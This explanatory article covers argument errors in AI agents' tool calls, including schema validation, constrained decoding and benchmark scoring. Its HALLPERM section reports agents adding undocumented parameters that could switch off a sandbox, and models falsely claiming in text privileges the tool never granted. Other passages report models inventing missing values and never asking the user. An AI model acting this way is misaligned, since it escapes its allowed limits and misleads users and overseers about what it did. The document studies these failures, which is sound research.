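# Wrong arguments in AI agents' tool calls: invalid types, out-of-range values, wrong objects, missing fields and invented options

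## Tool arguments and the five ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task using other software, for example to look up an order, edit a spreadsheet or send an email. The model produces only text, so it writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, and ordinary code carries it out. A tool call names one tool and supplies the values to run it with, such as a file path, a page number or a customer's identifier. These values are called arguments, and each one fills a parameter, which is a named slot that the tool defines.

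Agents can pick the right tool and still give it the wrong arguments. In *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tested two language models on 629 cases built from the interfaces of three business applications. One model passed a value of the wrong data type in 20 percent of the cases and the other in 45 percent, while neither picked the wrong tool in more than 3 percent. Both models date from 2024, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models.

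### From schema to result

Before an agent can use a tool, a developer has to describe it with a name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema. The schema is a machine-readable description of the parameters that gives their names, data types and allowed values, and specifies which are required. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange between application and model in five steps. The application sends the model the user's request together with the tool descriptions. The model responds with a tool call. The application runs the matching code with the arguments from the call, then sends the output back to the model. The model either writes its final answer or makes another call. The harness is the program around the model that runs the calls and returns the results.

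The model receives the schema as text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, a block of instructions to the model, in a syntax it has trained the model to read. The model returns the arguments as text too, in JSON, a plain notation for names and values, and the harness has to parse that text before it can run the tool. Unless a program enforces the schema, the arguments may not match it. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model sees the schema and the results but never the tool's code, so it has to guess whatever the description leaves out.

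Many tools are thin wrappers around a web service. The tool puts the arguments into a web request, and the service handles that request by its own rules, which the tool's schema may not reflect.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to agents, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Under the current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the harness sends a `tools/list` message to get each tool's name, description and `inputSchema`, and calls a tool by sending `tools/call` with its name and arguments. Servers must validate all inputs. When a value fails validation, the server returns a result marked as an error, and the harness should pass that result to the model so it can correct the call.

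Here is a schema, in the MCP format, for a tool that copies pages out of a PDF:

```json
{
  "name": "extract_pages",
  "description": "Copy a range of pages from a PDF into a new file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path":          { "type": "string" },
      "first_page":    { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "last_page":     { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
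      "output_format": { "type": "string", "enum": ["pdf", "png", "txt"] }
    },
    "required": ["path", "first_page", "last_page", "output_format"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Each `type` sets a data type, and `integer` excludes fractions. The `enum` lists the only allowed values, here three file formats. The `required` list contains the arguments that every call must include. The line `"additionalProperties": false` forbids any argument that the schema does not list. Without that line, which developers can easily leave out, a schema of this kind accepts extra arguments under any name.

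### Five wrong calls

Suppose a user asks for pages 3 to 5 of the March report as a PDF. The report is a 12-page file at `/work/march.pdf`, and the correct arguments are these:

```json
{ "path": "/work/march.pdf", "first_page": 3, "last_page": 5, "output_format": "pdf" }
```

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office and customer-service tasks, sorts agents' argument mistakes into five kinds, any of which can make this call go wrong.

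A type error is an argument of the wrong data type or basic numeric form. The agent writes `"first_page": 2.5`, or it puts the number in quotation marks, `"first_page": "3"`, which turns it into text. Liu and colleagues also include numbers that could not be valid for any target, such as a zero or negative interval between video frames. Page 0 is the equivalent here. Checking the call against the schema is enough to catch all three mistakes, though it catches page 0 only because the schema sets a minimum. Type errors tend to look trivial. Bandlamudi and colleagues recorded `'100'` in place of `100`, and `'Image'` in place of a list containing that word. Models also pass numbers where text is required. One help-desk tool took a ticket's status as text, but the model passed the number 302 as it appeared in the request.

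With `"last_page": 40`, the call is well formed and passes the schema, but the file ends at page 12. This is a range error, an argument outside the real limits of its target. The developer cannot write this limit into the schema because it varies from file to file, so a checker has to open the document and count its pages. A schema can include limits that belong to the tool, such as a maximum of 100 for a percentage. A call for pages 5 to 3 also passes the schema, since both pages exist and JSON Schema, the language of these descriptions, has no keyword for comparing one argument with another, so the tool's own code has to catch the error.

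A wrong-object error is an argument that points to the wrong thing, or to nothing. Liu and colleagues give broken web addresses, nonexistent image paths and edits to the wrong worksheet as examples. If the agent misspells a path as `/work/mrach.pdf`, the path passes the schema check, which accepts any string, but the tool finds no file and returns an error. If the agent instead writes `/work/may.pdf` and that file exists, the user receives three pages of the wrong report. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong call that returns an apparently normal result and no error. It can be detected only by a comparison with the user's request.

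Wrong objects are harder to catch when the argument is an identifier, because a person reading the call cannot tell a right identifier from a wrong one. In the Model Context Protocol specification's shopping cart example, one call creates a basket and returns the string `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to copy into every later call. A schema that requires only a string would also accept any other basket's identifier.

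If the agent leaves out `last_page`, the call has a missing argument. Checking the call against the schema catches this immediately because `last_page` is in the `required` list. If the developer had made `last_page` optional and set its default to the end of the document, the same omission would have produced ten pages instead of three, without an error.

Some arguments are required only under certain conditions, and a schema can include those conditions. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates this with a bank-transfer tool that requires an approval code for amounts above 10,000 dollars. In one version, the rule appeared only as prose in the parameter's description. A transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code passed the schema check, and the tool returned "transfer rejected" with no reason. In the other version, the schema stated the rule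 as a condition, so the check failed before the transfer code ran, and the error message named the missing field. The ledger enforced the rule in both versions, so no illegal transfer went through, but only the second version gave the agent the information it needed to correct the call.

A hallucinated argument is a parameter name or option that the tool does not support, such as `"dpi": 300` or `"output_format": "docx"`. Checking the call against this schema catches both, because `additionalProperties` rules out the invented name and the `enum` rules out the invented format. If `output_format` were a plain string, with the three formats listed only in its description, `docx` would pass the check and the mistake would show up only in the tool, if at all. Invented names are often close to real names. Bandlamudi and colleagues saw a model write `show_assigned_departments` for a parameter named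 `cansee_assigned_department`.

Better models still make these errors. The July 2026 blog post *Better Models* describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add made-up fields when they call the file-editing tool of Pi, an agent harness. The edit is usually correct, but the arguments do not match the schema, so Pi rejects the call and prompts the model to retry. Older Claude models did not add such fields.

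A developer can also have the schema enforced while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model, at each step, to output that fits the schema. OpenAI offers a similar strict mode, which requires the schema to forbid additional properties and to list every parameter as required, with an empty value (`null`) allowed for those that are really optional. Such settings can prevent mistakes that violate the schema, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum` and `maximum` among the constraints that the company's software library removes before it sends a schema to the model, so a numeric limit may still need a check afterwards. None of these settings prevents the mistakes with page 40 and the May report, because the schema permits both.

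### Wrong tools and fabricated values

In all five mistakes, the agent has chosen the right tool. If it opens the PDF with a plain-text reader, the call is useless even if the arguments are correct. Liu and colleagues classify choosing the wrong tool as a tool-call error, along with skipping a tool and calling one that does not exist.

Whether a mistake counts as an argument error or a wrong choice of tool depends partly on how developers divide operations among tools. If one tool extracts, deletes or rotates pages according to an `operation` parameter, an agent that deletes pages instead of extracting them has made an argument error. The same mistake would be a wrong choice of tool if each operation had its own tool.

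Fabricated values are harder to distinguish from the five kinds because the terminology is muddled. A fabricated value is well-formed but has no basis in the request or in earlier tool results. Suppose the user had asked for "the summary pages" of the March report, and the agent had written 3 and 5 without opening the file. Both are whole numbers, both pages exist, and the path is right, but the agent made the numbers up. The opposite is a grounded argument, which a checker can trace to the request or to an earlier tool result. A fabricated value can be correct by luck, so the output can look fine even though the agent's method was bad.

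Models often respond to an incomplete request by making up plausible values for the missing parameters. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a benchmark of unclear instructions in which models tended to do this instead of asking the user. Anthropic has warned developers that Haiku, its line of smaller models, may infer missing parameters. Strict schemas do not prevent this and may make it harder to see, because they can guarantee that every required field has a value of the right type, whether or not anybody supplied it.

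Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both unsupported arguments and fabricated values. Liu and colleagues use "hallucinated parameter" to mean an unsupported name or option. Albayaydh and colleagues report a broader term, "functional hallucination", for actions that are structurally plausible but wrong in meaning, including those with fabricated values. A checker with a complete schema can catch every unsupported name or option, but it catches a fabricated value only if the value also breaks a schema rule.

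### The same mistakes under other names

Three earlier studies sorted much the same mistakes into different classes. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines seven error patterns for tool-using models, three of which concern arguments. Bandlamudi and colleagues define four argument classes for REST APIs, the web interfaces of business software. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives five argument classes from the logs of an older tool-using model, ToolLLaMA. The table places mistakes from the PDF example in the classes that best fit them under each study's definitions.

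| Mistake | Liu and colleagues | Kokane and colleagues | Bandlamudi and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page number in quotation marks | Type | Incorrect type | Type mismatch | Specification mismatch |
| Page 40 of a 12-page file | Range | Incorrect value | Value mismatch | Specification mismatch |
| May report instead of March | Object selection | Incorrect value | Value mismatch | Task deviation |
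| `last_page` left out | Missing | Incorrect value | Missing parameter | Missing information |
| Invented name, `dpi` | Hallucinated | Incorrect name | Incorrect parameter | Hallucination name |
| Invented option, `docx` | Hallucinated | Incorrect value | Value mismatch | Specification mismatch |
| `png` where the user asked for PDF | No clear class | Incorrect value | Value mismatch | Task deviation |

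Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Xiong and colleagues define a specification mismatch as a departure from the tool's documentation. That documentation wouldn't give the length of a particular file, so the page 40 example could also count as a task deviation.

Kokane and colleagues' "incorrect value" class covers five of the seven rows and explicitly includes omitted arguments. Their rate for it therefore cannot be compared with anyone else's rate for wrong values. Xiong and colleagues' specification mismatch class combines type errors, range errors and invented options. In one of their examples, an agent called a search-trends tool with the region "world", which the tool did not support. Liu and colleagues would call that a hallucinated parameter.

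Error classes with nearly the same name can also differ in meaning. In the PDF example, "missing" means that a required argument is absent. Xiong and colleagues also count arguments that are optional for the tool but needed for the task. In one of their logs, a user wanted the likely gender of someone named Alex from the United States. The agent passed the name without the country. A schema check would not have caught the omission, and the tool returned "male" with a probability of 0.95 and no error.

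Xiong and colleagues have one class, redundant information, that has no counterpart in the other three taxonomies. In this class, the agent fabricates a value for an optional slot that the user never mentioned. In their example, the agent restricted a job search to the United States when the user had not named a country. The value is valid and the call succeeds, but the restriction narrows the results.

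The classes overlap even within one study. When a user asked for page 5 of a message board, an agent set `page_size` to 5 instead of setting `page`. Xiong and colleagues use this case to illustrate hallucinated names, but the call is also missing the page number. They found more than one failure pattern in over half of their failed runs.

The studies also count different things. Kokane and colleagues report the share of calls without a given error, so a higher figure is better. Bandlamudi and colleagues report the share of test cases in which a class of error occurs at least once, and one test case can fall into several classes. Liu and colleagues went through failed tasks by hand and counted errors. These figures can't be added across studies, and sometimes not within one study. On 134 help-desk test cases, Bandlamudi and colleagues measured rates of 0.50 for wrong types, 0.33 for wrong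 values, 0.21 for missing parameters and 0.21 for invented names. These rates add up to 1.25, although 11 percent of the cases had no error.

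## Checking a call against the schema and against a reference answer: Gecko and the Berkeley leaderboard

The simplest check on an argument compares the call with the tool's schema. It needs no file, database or knowledge of what the user wanted, so a harness can run it before every call. Benchmark designers can check more because they wrote the tasks and recorded a reference answer for each one, which is the call or set of calls they accept as correct. A call with a valid but wrong value passes the schema check but fails the comparison with the reference answer. In most published counts, such errors far outnumber wrong types and invented names.

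### Schema validation step by step

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that stands in for an agent's real tools. The agent sends its calls to Gecko, which checks the arguments, makes up a plausible result and assesses whether the task is complete. The agent can then correct its mistakes before it calls the real tools, when a bad call might publish a post or cost money.

Gecko parses each call and looks up the tool's schema in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. It then applies a set of fixed rules:

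1. Every required field must be present.
2. The call may not contain a field that the schema does not declare.
3. Each value must have the declared type, such as integer, string or array.
4. Each value must respect the schema's constraints: numeric minimums and maximums, enums, and limits on the length or pattern of a string. A pattern might accept only dates written as YYYY-MM-DD, for example.

If a call breaks a rule, Gecko returns an error message to the agent and does not simulate the tool.

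The table applies these rules to the wrong calls from the PDF example. It assumes that the conversion to OpenAPI, which Gecko does with a language model, preserves the `enum` and the `minimum`.

| Wrong argument | Kind of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `"first_page": 2.5` or `"3"` | Type | Fails: not an integer |
| `"first_page": 0` | Type | Fails: below the minimum |
| `"last_page": 40` | Range | Passes |
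| `"path": "/work/may.pdf"` | Wrong object | Passes |
| `last_page` left out | Missing argument | Fails: required field absent |
| `"dpi": 300` | Hallucinated argument | Fails: undeclared field |
| `"output_format": "docx"` | Hallucinated argument | Fails: not in the enum |

Gecko is stricter than ordinary JSON Schema in that it rejects every undeclared field, so it would catch `dpi` even if the developer had forgotten `"additionalProperties": false`.

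The calls for page 40 and the May report pass the first check. Gecko can then run an optional second check, in which a language model looks for values that fit the schema but make no sense, such as "Seattle" in a country field or a negative age. This is unlikely to stop either call, because the model receives only the call and the schema, and neither contains the length of the file or the user's request for the March report.

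The instructions for this check also favour acceptance. When the model is uncertain about a value, it must treat the value as valid. It must also read examples in a description as a category, so a job-type field with the examples "full-time, part-time" also accepts "internship". By that logic, `docx` would probably pass if the developer had listed the three output formats in the description instead of in an `enum`. However, one instruction could cause false alarms because it gives 0 to 12 as the reasonable range for a clock hour, which would rule out 3 p.m. written as 15. When the model rejects a value, its message names the argument and the reason but may not suggest a correct value.

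### How many errors Gecko catches

Zhang and colleagues tested the validator on single-call tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used tool-calling benchmark. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote a call for each task. The researchers treated a call as correct if BFCL's own scorer passed it. If the scorer failed it, human annotators labelled the error syntactic when the call broke the schema, and semantic when the call fitted the schema but had an unsuitable value.

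The researchers then ran the validator on the same calls, using three different language models as the checker. With all three, it accepted every correct call and caught every syntactic error. It caught 71 percent of the semantic errors with GPT-4o, 69 percent with GPT-4.1-nano and 63 percent with Qwen-2.5-7B.

The perfect score on syntactic errors shows little more than that the rules work as intended, since the annotators' definition of a syntactic error nearly matches the rules. The semantic figures are more informative but harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues give no counts behind the percentages and the annotators had no label for a correct call that BFCL had wrongly failed. BFCL does fail some correct calls, so some of the errors that the validator "missed" may not have been errors.

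Argument checks also contribute little to success on longer tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, in which the user makes several requests in a row, GPT-4o solved 61.0 percent on its own and 72.0 percent with Gecko's feedback. Removing the argument checks lowered the figure only to 70.5 percent, while removing the final stage, in which a language model compares the simulated results with a checklist drawn from the user's request, lowered it to 61.5 percent. That final stage has the information to catch the May report. In the paper's example, an agent creates a folder in the wrong directory, and its arguments pass every check. Gecko detects the mistake only when it compares the result with the task.

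### A narrower definition of a valid call

Software that "validates" tool calls does not always check as much as Gecko. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Try, Check and Retry*, use a schema check to help models that have to choose from a long list of tools. They split the list into groups and let the model attempt a call with each group. They discard the invalid calls, then give the model only the tools from the valid calls for a final attempt. Their formula for validity gives each output a score of 1 or 0. In simplified notation, it is a product of four tests:

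$$
\text{valid}(o) = \text{call}(o) \times \text{name}(o) \times \text{arguments}(o) \times \text{types}(o)
$$

Here $o$ is the model's output for one group of tools, which is either a call or nothing. Each factor is 1 if the output passes the test and 0 if it fails:

- Call: the model made a call at all.
- Name: the tool exists in the set of tools.
- Arguments: the argument names match the schema, and no required argument is missing.
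- Types: each value has the declared data type.

A single failed test therefore makes the whole output invalid.

None of these tests covers numeric limits or enums, so page 0, page 40, `docx` and the May report would all count as valid. A valid call may also use the wrong tool, which is why the model gets a final attempt. With 20 tools to choose from, the method raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 29.5 to 54.6 percent over two benchmarks. That gain comes from the grouping, the check and the retry together, so it does not show how much the check alone contributes.

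### Blocking invalid calls while the model writes

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing the call. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs the model picks one. With constrained decoding, the program also tracks the current position in the schema, sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero, and picks from the rest.

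Suppose the model is writing `"first_page": 2` in a call to the PDF tool. The schema requires an integer, so the program blocks a quotation mark before the number and a decimal point after the 2. After `"output_format": "p`, the model can continue only towards `pdf` or `png`. The program blocks the closing brace until all four required fields are there, and it blocks undeclared field names such as `dpi`.

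This is the technique behind the strict modes of Anthropic and OpenAI. It guarantees the form of the call only for the parts of the schema that the provider enforces. Anthropic's library, for example, drops numeric limits, so the model could still write page 0. If a reply reaches its length limit halfway through a call, the call will be incomplete whatever the schema requires. The technique also doesn't prevent the errors with page 40 and the May report.

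Constrained decoding can also turn an error that a checker would have caught into one that it can't. If the user asks for the pages as a Word document, an unconstrained model might write `docx`. The call would then fail the schema check, and the model could tell the user that the tool doesn't support this format. A constrained model has to write `pdf`, `png` or `txt`, so the call passes. Similarly, a constrained model that begins the call without knowing the last page has to write some number before it can close the brace.

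### How BFCL scores an argument

A benchmark can detect these wrong values because it includes the right ones. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the 2025 paper on the benchmark, describes a method that can cover thousands of functions. For much of BFCL's scoring, the scorer parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name, the argument names and their values. It then compares each part with the reference answer, without running the tools.

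The scorer checks that the function's name matches, that the required arguments are present, and that each value has the right type. It then looks for each value in a list of acceptable values for that argument. If any check fails, the whole call counts as wrong.

A reference answer for the PDF task would look like this in BFCL's style:

```json
{
  "extract_pages": {
    "path": ["/work/march.pdf"],
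    "first_page": [3],
    "last_page": [5],
    "output_format": ["pdf"]
  }
}
```

Page 40 and the May report both fail when compared with this reference, even though the scorer has no access to either file. A made-up value still passes if it happens to be correct, because the scorer does not check where the value came from.

Each argument has a list of accepted values because a correct value can often be written in several ways. One BFCL task asks for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Switchcraft* that "Illinois" and "IL" are equally good for the state, and that the three calls can come in any order. A fair scorer has to accept all of these variants, so somebody has to think of them in advance.

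### Correct calls that the scorer rejects

Agarwal and colleagues needed reliable scores to train a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. They ran BFCL's scorer on GPT-5.3-chat's outputs for BFCL and four other task sets, and looked at the calls the scorer rejected.

In one case, the model wrote the date as "15 June", but the reference answer listed only "15th June". The argument had the right name, and its value was a string, as the schema required. The scorer still marked the whole call as wrong, even though both strings mean the same day.

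Another rejected call asked for a list of top players with `limit=50`. BFCL's scorer reported a missing parameter because the reference answer also contained `page=0`. According to the tool's description, `page` is 0 by default, so the call would have returned the same result with or without it. A false failure like this affects the total score and also inflates the count of missing arguments.

The other problems Agarwal and colleagues describe concern lists and nested values. The scorer rejected a search for the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" because the reference answer listed them in the opposite order. It also crashed on values of the type `object`, which JSON Schema uses for a set of named fields, and counted the crash as a wrong answer. In one such case, the model's call was identical to the reference answer.

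Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own scorer to fix these problems and compared it with BFCL's on 2,351 single-turn BFCL tasks. BFCL's scorer passed 84.1 percent of the calls and theirs passed 86.7 percent. Their scorer accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected, and rejected six that BFCL's accepted. BFCL's pass rate implies that its scorer rejected about 373 calls, so the 67 make up nearly a fifth of its rejections.

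Some of the 67 may be real errors, because the new scorer can accept phrases that are similar but name different things. When two strings of several words differ, it uses a small language model to measure how similar they are, and accepts the call if the similarity is above a fixed threshold. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed a random sample of entries by hand, but they do not report confirming all 67 this way.

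The two scorers disagreed far more on the other four sets, whose data came in forms BFCL's scorer was not written for. On ConFETTI, a set of conversations, BFCL's scorer passed none of the calls, while the new scorer passed 53 percent. Anyone who reuses BFCL's scorer on their own tools could therefore mistake the scorer's failures for the model's.

### Audits of the reference answers

A scorer can also be wrong because the reference answer is wrong. In the broadest published audit of BFCL, three experts reviewed the full record of 200 BFCL tasks attempted by the model MiniMax-M2.7 (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026). They disagreed with BFCL's official verdict on 40 tasks (20 percent).

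The figure covers every cause of disagreement, so it is not an error rate for the reference answers. Vaghasiya and colleagues list incorrect reference answers among the faults of rule-based benchmarks but do not count them separately for BFCL. Their detailed breakdown covers only 50 multi-turn tasks, which BFCL scores by running the calls in a simulated environment and comparing its final state with the expected one. BFCL marked 25 of these tasks as failed, 20 of them because the states did not match. Some of the 20 were real failures in which the agent had skipped a required action, but in others the states differed only in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the task.

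Agarwal and colleagues counted wrong reference answers in ConFETTI rather than BFCL. They had GPT-5 flag suspicious entries, and a person then accepted, rejected or edited each proposed correction. They changed 71 of the 506 reference answers, or 14 percent.

They also edited the user's side of 86 conversations, nearly always because a date had no year. For example, a user might ask to "fly on the 25th of December" when the reference answer contained 2023-12-25. A model could match this only by guessing the year, so the benchmark in effect rewarded a made-up value and would have penalized a model that asked the user which year they meant.

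Reference answers can be much cleaner than this. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark designed to sort tool-calling errors by cause, reports that three human reviewers checked 300 of its 3,000 cases and judged between 96.3 and 96.7 percent of the reference answers valid. Still, an error rate of 3 to 4 percent matters when the best models differ by only a few points.

### Counts of errors by kind

Counts based on reference answers are scarce and mostly small. Zhang and colleagues examined 47 BFCL tasks that a model failed on its own and solved with Gecko's feedback. In the 19 single-turn tasks, they found missing or superfluous calls in ten, wrong argument content in seven and missing parameters in two. Of the 28 multi-turn tasks, 12 involved wrong arguments, 16 involved incomplete plans and nine involved wrong tools; a task could count in more than one class. The sample leaves out every failure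 that Gecko's feedback did not fix, so it may not be typical.

An older benchmark, *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), provides a larger comparison, but only for models that are now out of date. It checked agents' calls against annotated solutions to 1,024 test cases and reported each kind of error as a share of all errors. For GPT-4o, 15.5 percent of errors were wrong values, 8.1 percent were hallucinated values and only 0.2 percent were hallucinated parameter names. For o1, an early reasoning model, the corresponding shares were 11.4, 5.1 and 0.2 percent.

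Nearly all the remaining errors, 76 percent for GPT-4o and 83 percent for o1, were in the choice of tool. These figures probably understate argument errors, because the scorer stopped following a solution at the first action that did not match. If an agent called the wrong tool early on, any later argument errors went uncounted.

In the help-desk tests by Bandlamudi and colleagues, wrong types were more common than wrong values. A harness that enforces types would have caught the wrong types before any call ran, but not the wrong values.

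The largest gap between wrong values and other argument errors comes from a study that involved no agent. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a pipeline that reads an MCP server's tool descriptions and writes test scenarios, each consisting of a user's request and the calls that should fulfil it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the calls, so the errors are mistakes in draft answer keys. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the calls without reference answers.

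The grader attributed 223 records to inaccurate values, 44 to irrelevant arguments, 35 to the wrong format, 31 to wrong types, 16 to incompleteness and 11 to wrong names. Many of the wrong values came from a server for the version-control program Git, whose tools average 11 parameters each. Seven of the tools have a parameter called `ref`, which means different things in different tools. In one it sets the commit to start from, and in another it sets the version to compare against.

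Some records must appear more than once in these six counts, which add up to 360, because the paper's percentages imply only about 227 records with any argument error. Yet Karumuri and colleagues say they assigned each faulty record only to the class with the lowest score. The grading rules may partly explain the discrepancy. When an argument is missing or has the wrong name, the grader also sets the scores for value, type and format to zero, so one mistake can look like several.

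This problem does not change the ranking. Even if all 27 records with wrong names or incomplete arguments also appear under values, removing them leaves 196 value errors. A second grader from another company's model family also assigned far more errors to values than to any other class.

The pipeline ran its model in a mode that enforces a schema, but that schema described the format of the scenario. It evidently did not restrict calls to the available tools, because three of the 893 calls used Git commands that the server did not have. The low counts of type and name errors are therefore not evidence for constrained decoding.

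A language model's grades are also least reliable on arguments. *PluginEval* had three people review its automatic grader's verdicts. They confirmed all 50 missed calls and all 50 unnecessary calls in the sample. Of 100 cases labelled as parameter errors, the three reviewers confirmed 93, 92 and 88.

Graders also make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong calls. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong language model as a scorer but abandoned it, partly because it often passed calls with subtly wrong values.

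## Page limits, file paths and image regions: the TOBench tasks

Outside a benchmark, nobody has recorded the correct call in advance, so a checker has no reference answer. It can still catch some wrong values by looking at the target of the call. For example, a call that asks for page 40 of the March report must be wrong, because the report has only 12 pages. A checker can test page numbers, timestamps, image regions and file paths this way, and these arguments are common in TOBench tasks.

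### The tasks and the scores

Liu and colleagues published TOBench in May 2026. It has 100 tasks that involve documents, images, audio and video. Agents work on them through 27 MCP servers with 324 tools in total. In one task, a customer complains that a courier smashed a food delivery and supplies a video as evidence. The agent has to look up order 35536 in a spreadsheet, find the incident in the video and write a report named `incident_report.docx`.

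Each task has its own checks. Programs check file names, worksheet names and formats, and a model that can read images judges things like layout. An agent must pass every check to succeed, so one misplaced picture or misnamed file fails the task. The four highest-scoring models averaged 18 to 28 tool calls per task. An agent that got 98 percent of its calls right and never corrected its mistakes would finish a 25-call task without an error only about 60 percent of the time.

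The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41 percent of the tasks, while people completed 94 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus tied for second place at 32 percent. The published percentages imply that 39 of the tasks were easy and 23 were hard. Qwen3.5-Plus completed 26 of the easy tasks and two of the hard ones, and no model completed more than three hard tasks. Liu and colleagues say they tested 15 models, but their results table lists 18.

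All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and in May the project's leaderboard had no results for newer ones. On a separate Scale Labs leaderboard for tool use on images, the newer Muse Spark 1.1 scores 44.8, against 29.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best current agents would therefore probably score above 41 percent on TOBench.

### Argument errors in the failed runs

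Wrong tool calls and wrong arguments were the most widespread obstacle to carrying out a task in the failed runs. Many runs failed at this stage, before the agent had to interpret an image or a video. Stronger models made fewer schema mistakes, and their remaining errors were mostly in understanding images, sound and video and in checking the finished work. Weaker models made both kinds of error. The size of the difference is hard to judge because the counts for each model are given only in a heatmap.

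It is also unclear whether people or a model sorted the errors. Liu and colleagues describe the work as manual, but in their published code Gemini 3 Pro labels each failed run and a script counts the labels. The code's instructions don't mention human review, though people may have corrected the labels separately. Gemini 3 Pro also simulates the user and acts as a judge in the benchmark, and it is one of the models tested.

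*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on similar tasks, which combine images with 232 MCP tools, and also found persistent problems with the accuracy of arguments. It matches each call to a reference call by text similarity, which is a poor way to check whether an argument exceeds a limit, since "page 4" and "page 40" are very similar as text.

*HALLPERM*, a paper from a 2026 symposium of the AI research association AAAI, also suggests that schema mistakes have become rare. Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested whether agents stay within a tool's documented parameters when the task requires more. Five of their six tools had risky parameters that the server would accept but the schema did not mention. For example, the schema for a code-running tool listed only `code`, but the server also accepted `sandbox`, which could switch off the barrier between the code and the rest of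 the computer. The user asked the agent to run code outside the sandbox. The researchers ran 768 tests, covering the six tools with 16 models, four phrasings of each request and two system prompts.

Alam and colleagues report two measures:

- The Implicit Privilege Escalation Rate is the share of tests in which the call contains a risky undocumented parameter. It was 0.78 percent, or six tests in 768.
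- The Semantic Risk Rate is the share of tests in which the model's text claims a privilege that the tool did not grant. It was 65.95 percent. In one such test, the model sent only `code` but wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox.

A stricter system prompt told the models to send only documented parameters. The escalation rate fell from 0.93 to 0.60 percent, a difference of a few calls at most, while the semantic rate rose from 64.6 to 67.3 percent.

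The escalation rate probably understates how often models invent arguments, because it counts only names that the server would accept. Guesses at nonexistent parameters fall in another class. The semantic rate may be too high. It reached 100 percent for the code-running tool, which would mean that no model declined in any of the 128 tests, even under the stricter prompt. The ordinary prompt also told models to try their best to do the task with the tool anyway.

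The limits in *HALLPERM* apply to parameter names, and a schema check can enforce them by rejecting undeclared fields. The study had no working tools behind the schemas, so it could not test whether agents stay within the length of a file or the size of an image.

### Facts outside the schema

A tool's schema is the same for every file, so the checker needs information from outside the schema to catch an out-of-range value or a reference to a nonexistent object.

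| Argument | Fact needed | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| PDF page | Number of pages | The PDF |
| Video timestamp | Length of the video | The video file's metadata |
| Crop box | Width and height in pixels | The image file |
| Worksheet | Names of the worksheets | The workbook |
| Input path | Whether the file exists | The file system |
| Output path | Whether the folder exists | The file system |
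| Web address | Whether a page loads | A request to the address |

Without such a check, the agent has to rely on whatever error the tool happens to produce. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VICoT-Agent*, describe an agent that analyses satellite images by detecting objects, cropping regions and sharpening them. They print some of its errors in full. One reads "No such file or directory" and gives a path that contains `temp/temp`, so a repeated folder name is the likely cause. Another comes from the image library OpenCV and includes this:

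```text
(-215:Assertion failed) !_img.empty() in function 'imwrite'
```

The message means that the program tried to save an empty image, but it doesn't show which argument caused this. One possible cause is a crop box outside the image. OpenCV's Python version stores images as NumPy arrays, and NumPy returns an empty array when the requested region is entirely beyond the edge. If the region is only partly beyond the edge, NumPy returns the part that exists. Neither case produces an error during the crop.

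In another run, the agent correctly suspected that its crop box was too large or its path was wrong. It decided to check the image's dimensions, but none of its ten tools was for reading them. Instead, it called the object detector with "image size" as the object to find, although that isn't something visible in the picture.

Wang and colleagues found that wrong paths, coordinates and types occurred even at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They do not report how often. For their main accuracy figure, 92.3 percent with GPT-4o, they count a call as correct if it names the right tool, even if its arguments are wrong.

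Similar errors occur with live services. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ran models' calls on real MCP servers for maps, files, web browsing, search, payments and finance. A map service rejected coordinates with the message "The range of input latitude and longitude is invalid". Browser tools failed when agents tried to save screenshots in folders that did not exist. Agents also gave search tools invalid web addresses.

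Unlike the page limit in the page 40 error, the limits on coordinates are the same everywhere. Latitude runs from −90 to 90 and longitude from −180 to 180, so the developer could have put both ranges in the schema. Even then, the schema would catch only some swapped coordinates. Swapping Tokyo's latitude and longitude (about 36 and 140) gives an impossible latitude, but swapping New York's (about 41 and −74) gives a valid point in Antarctica.

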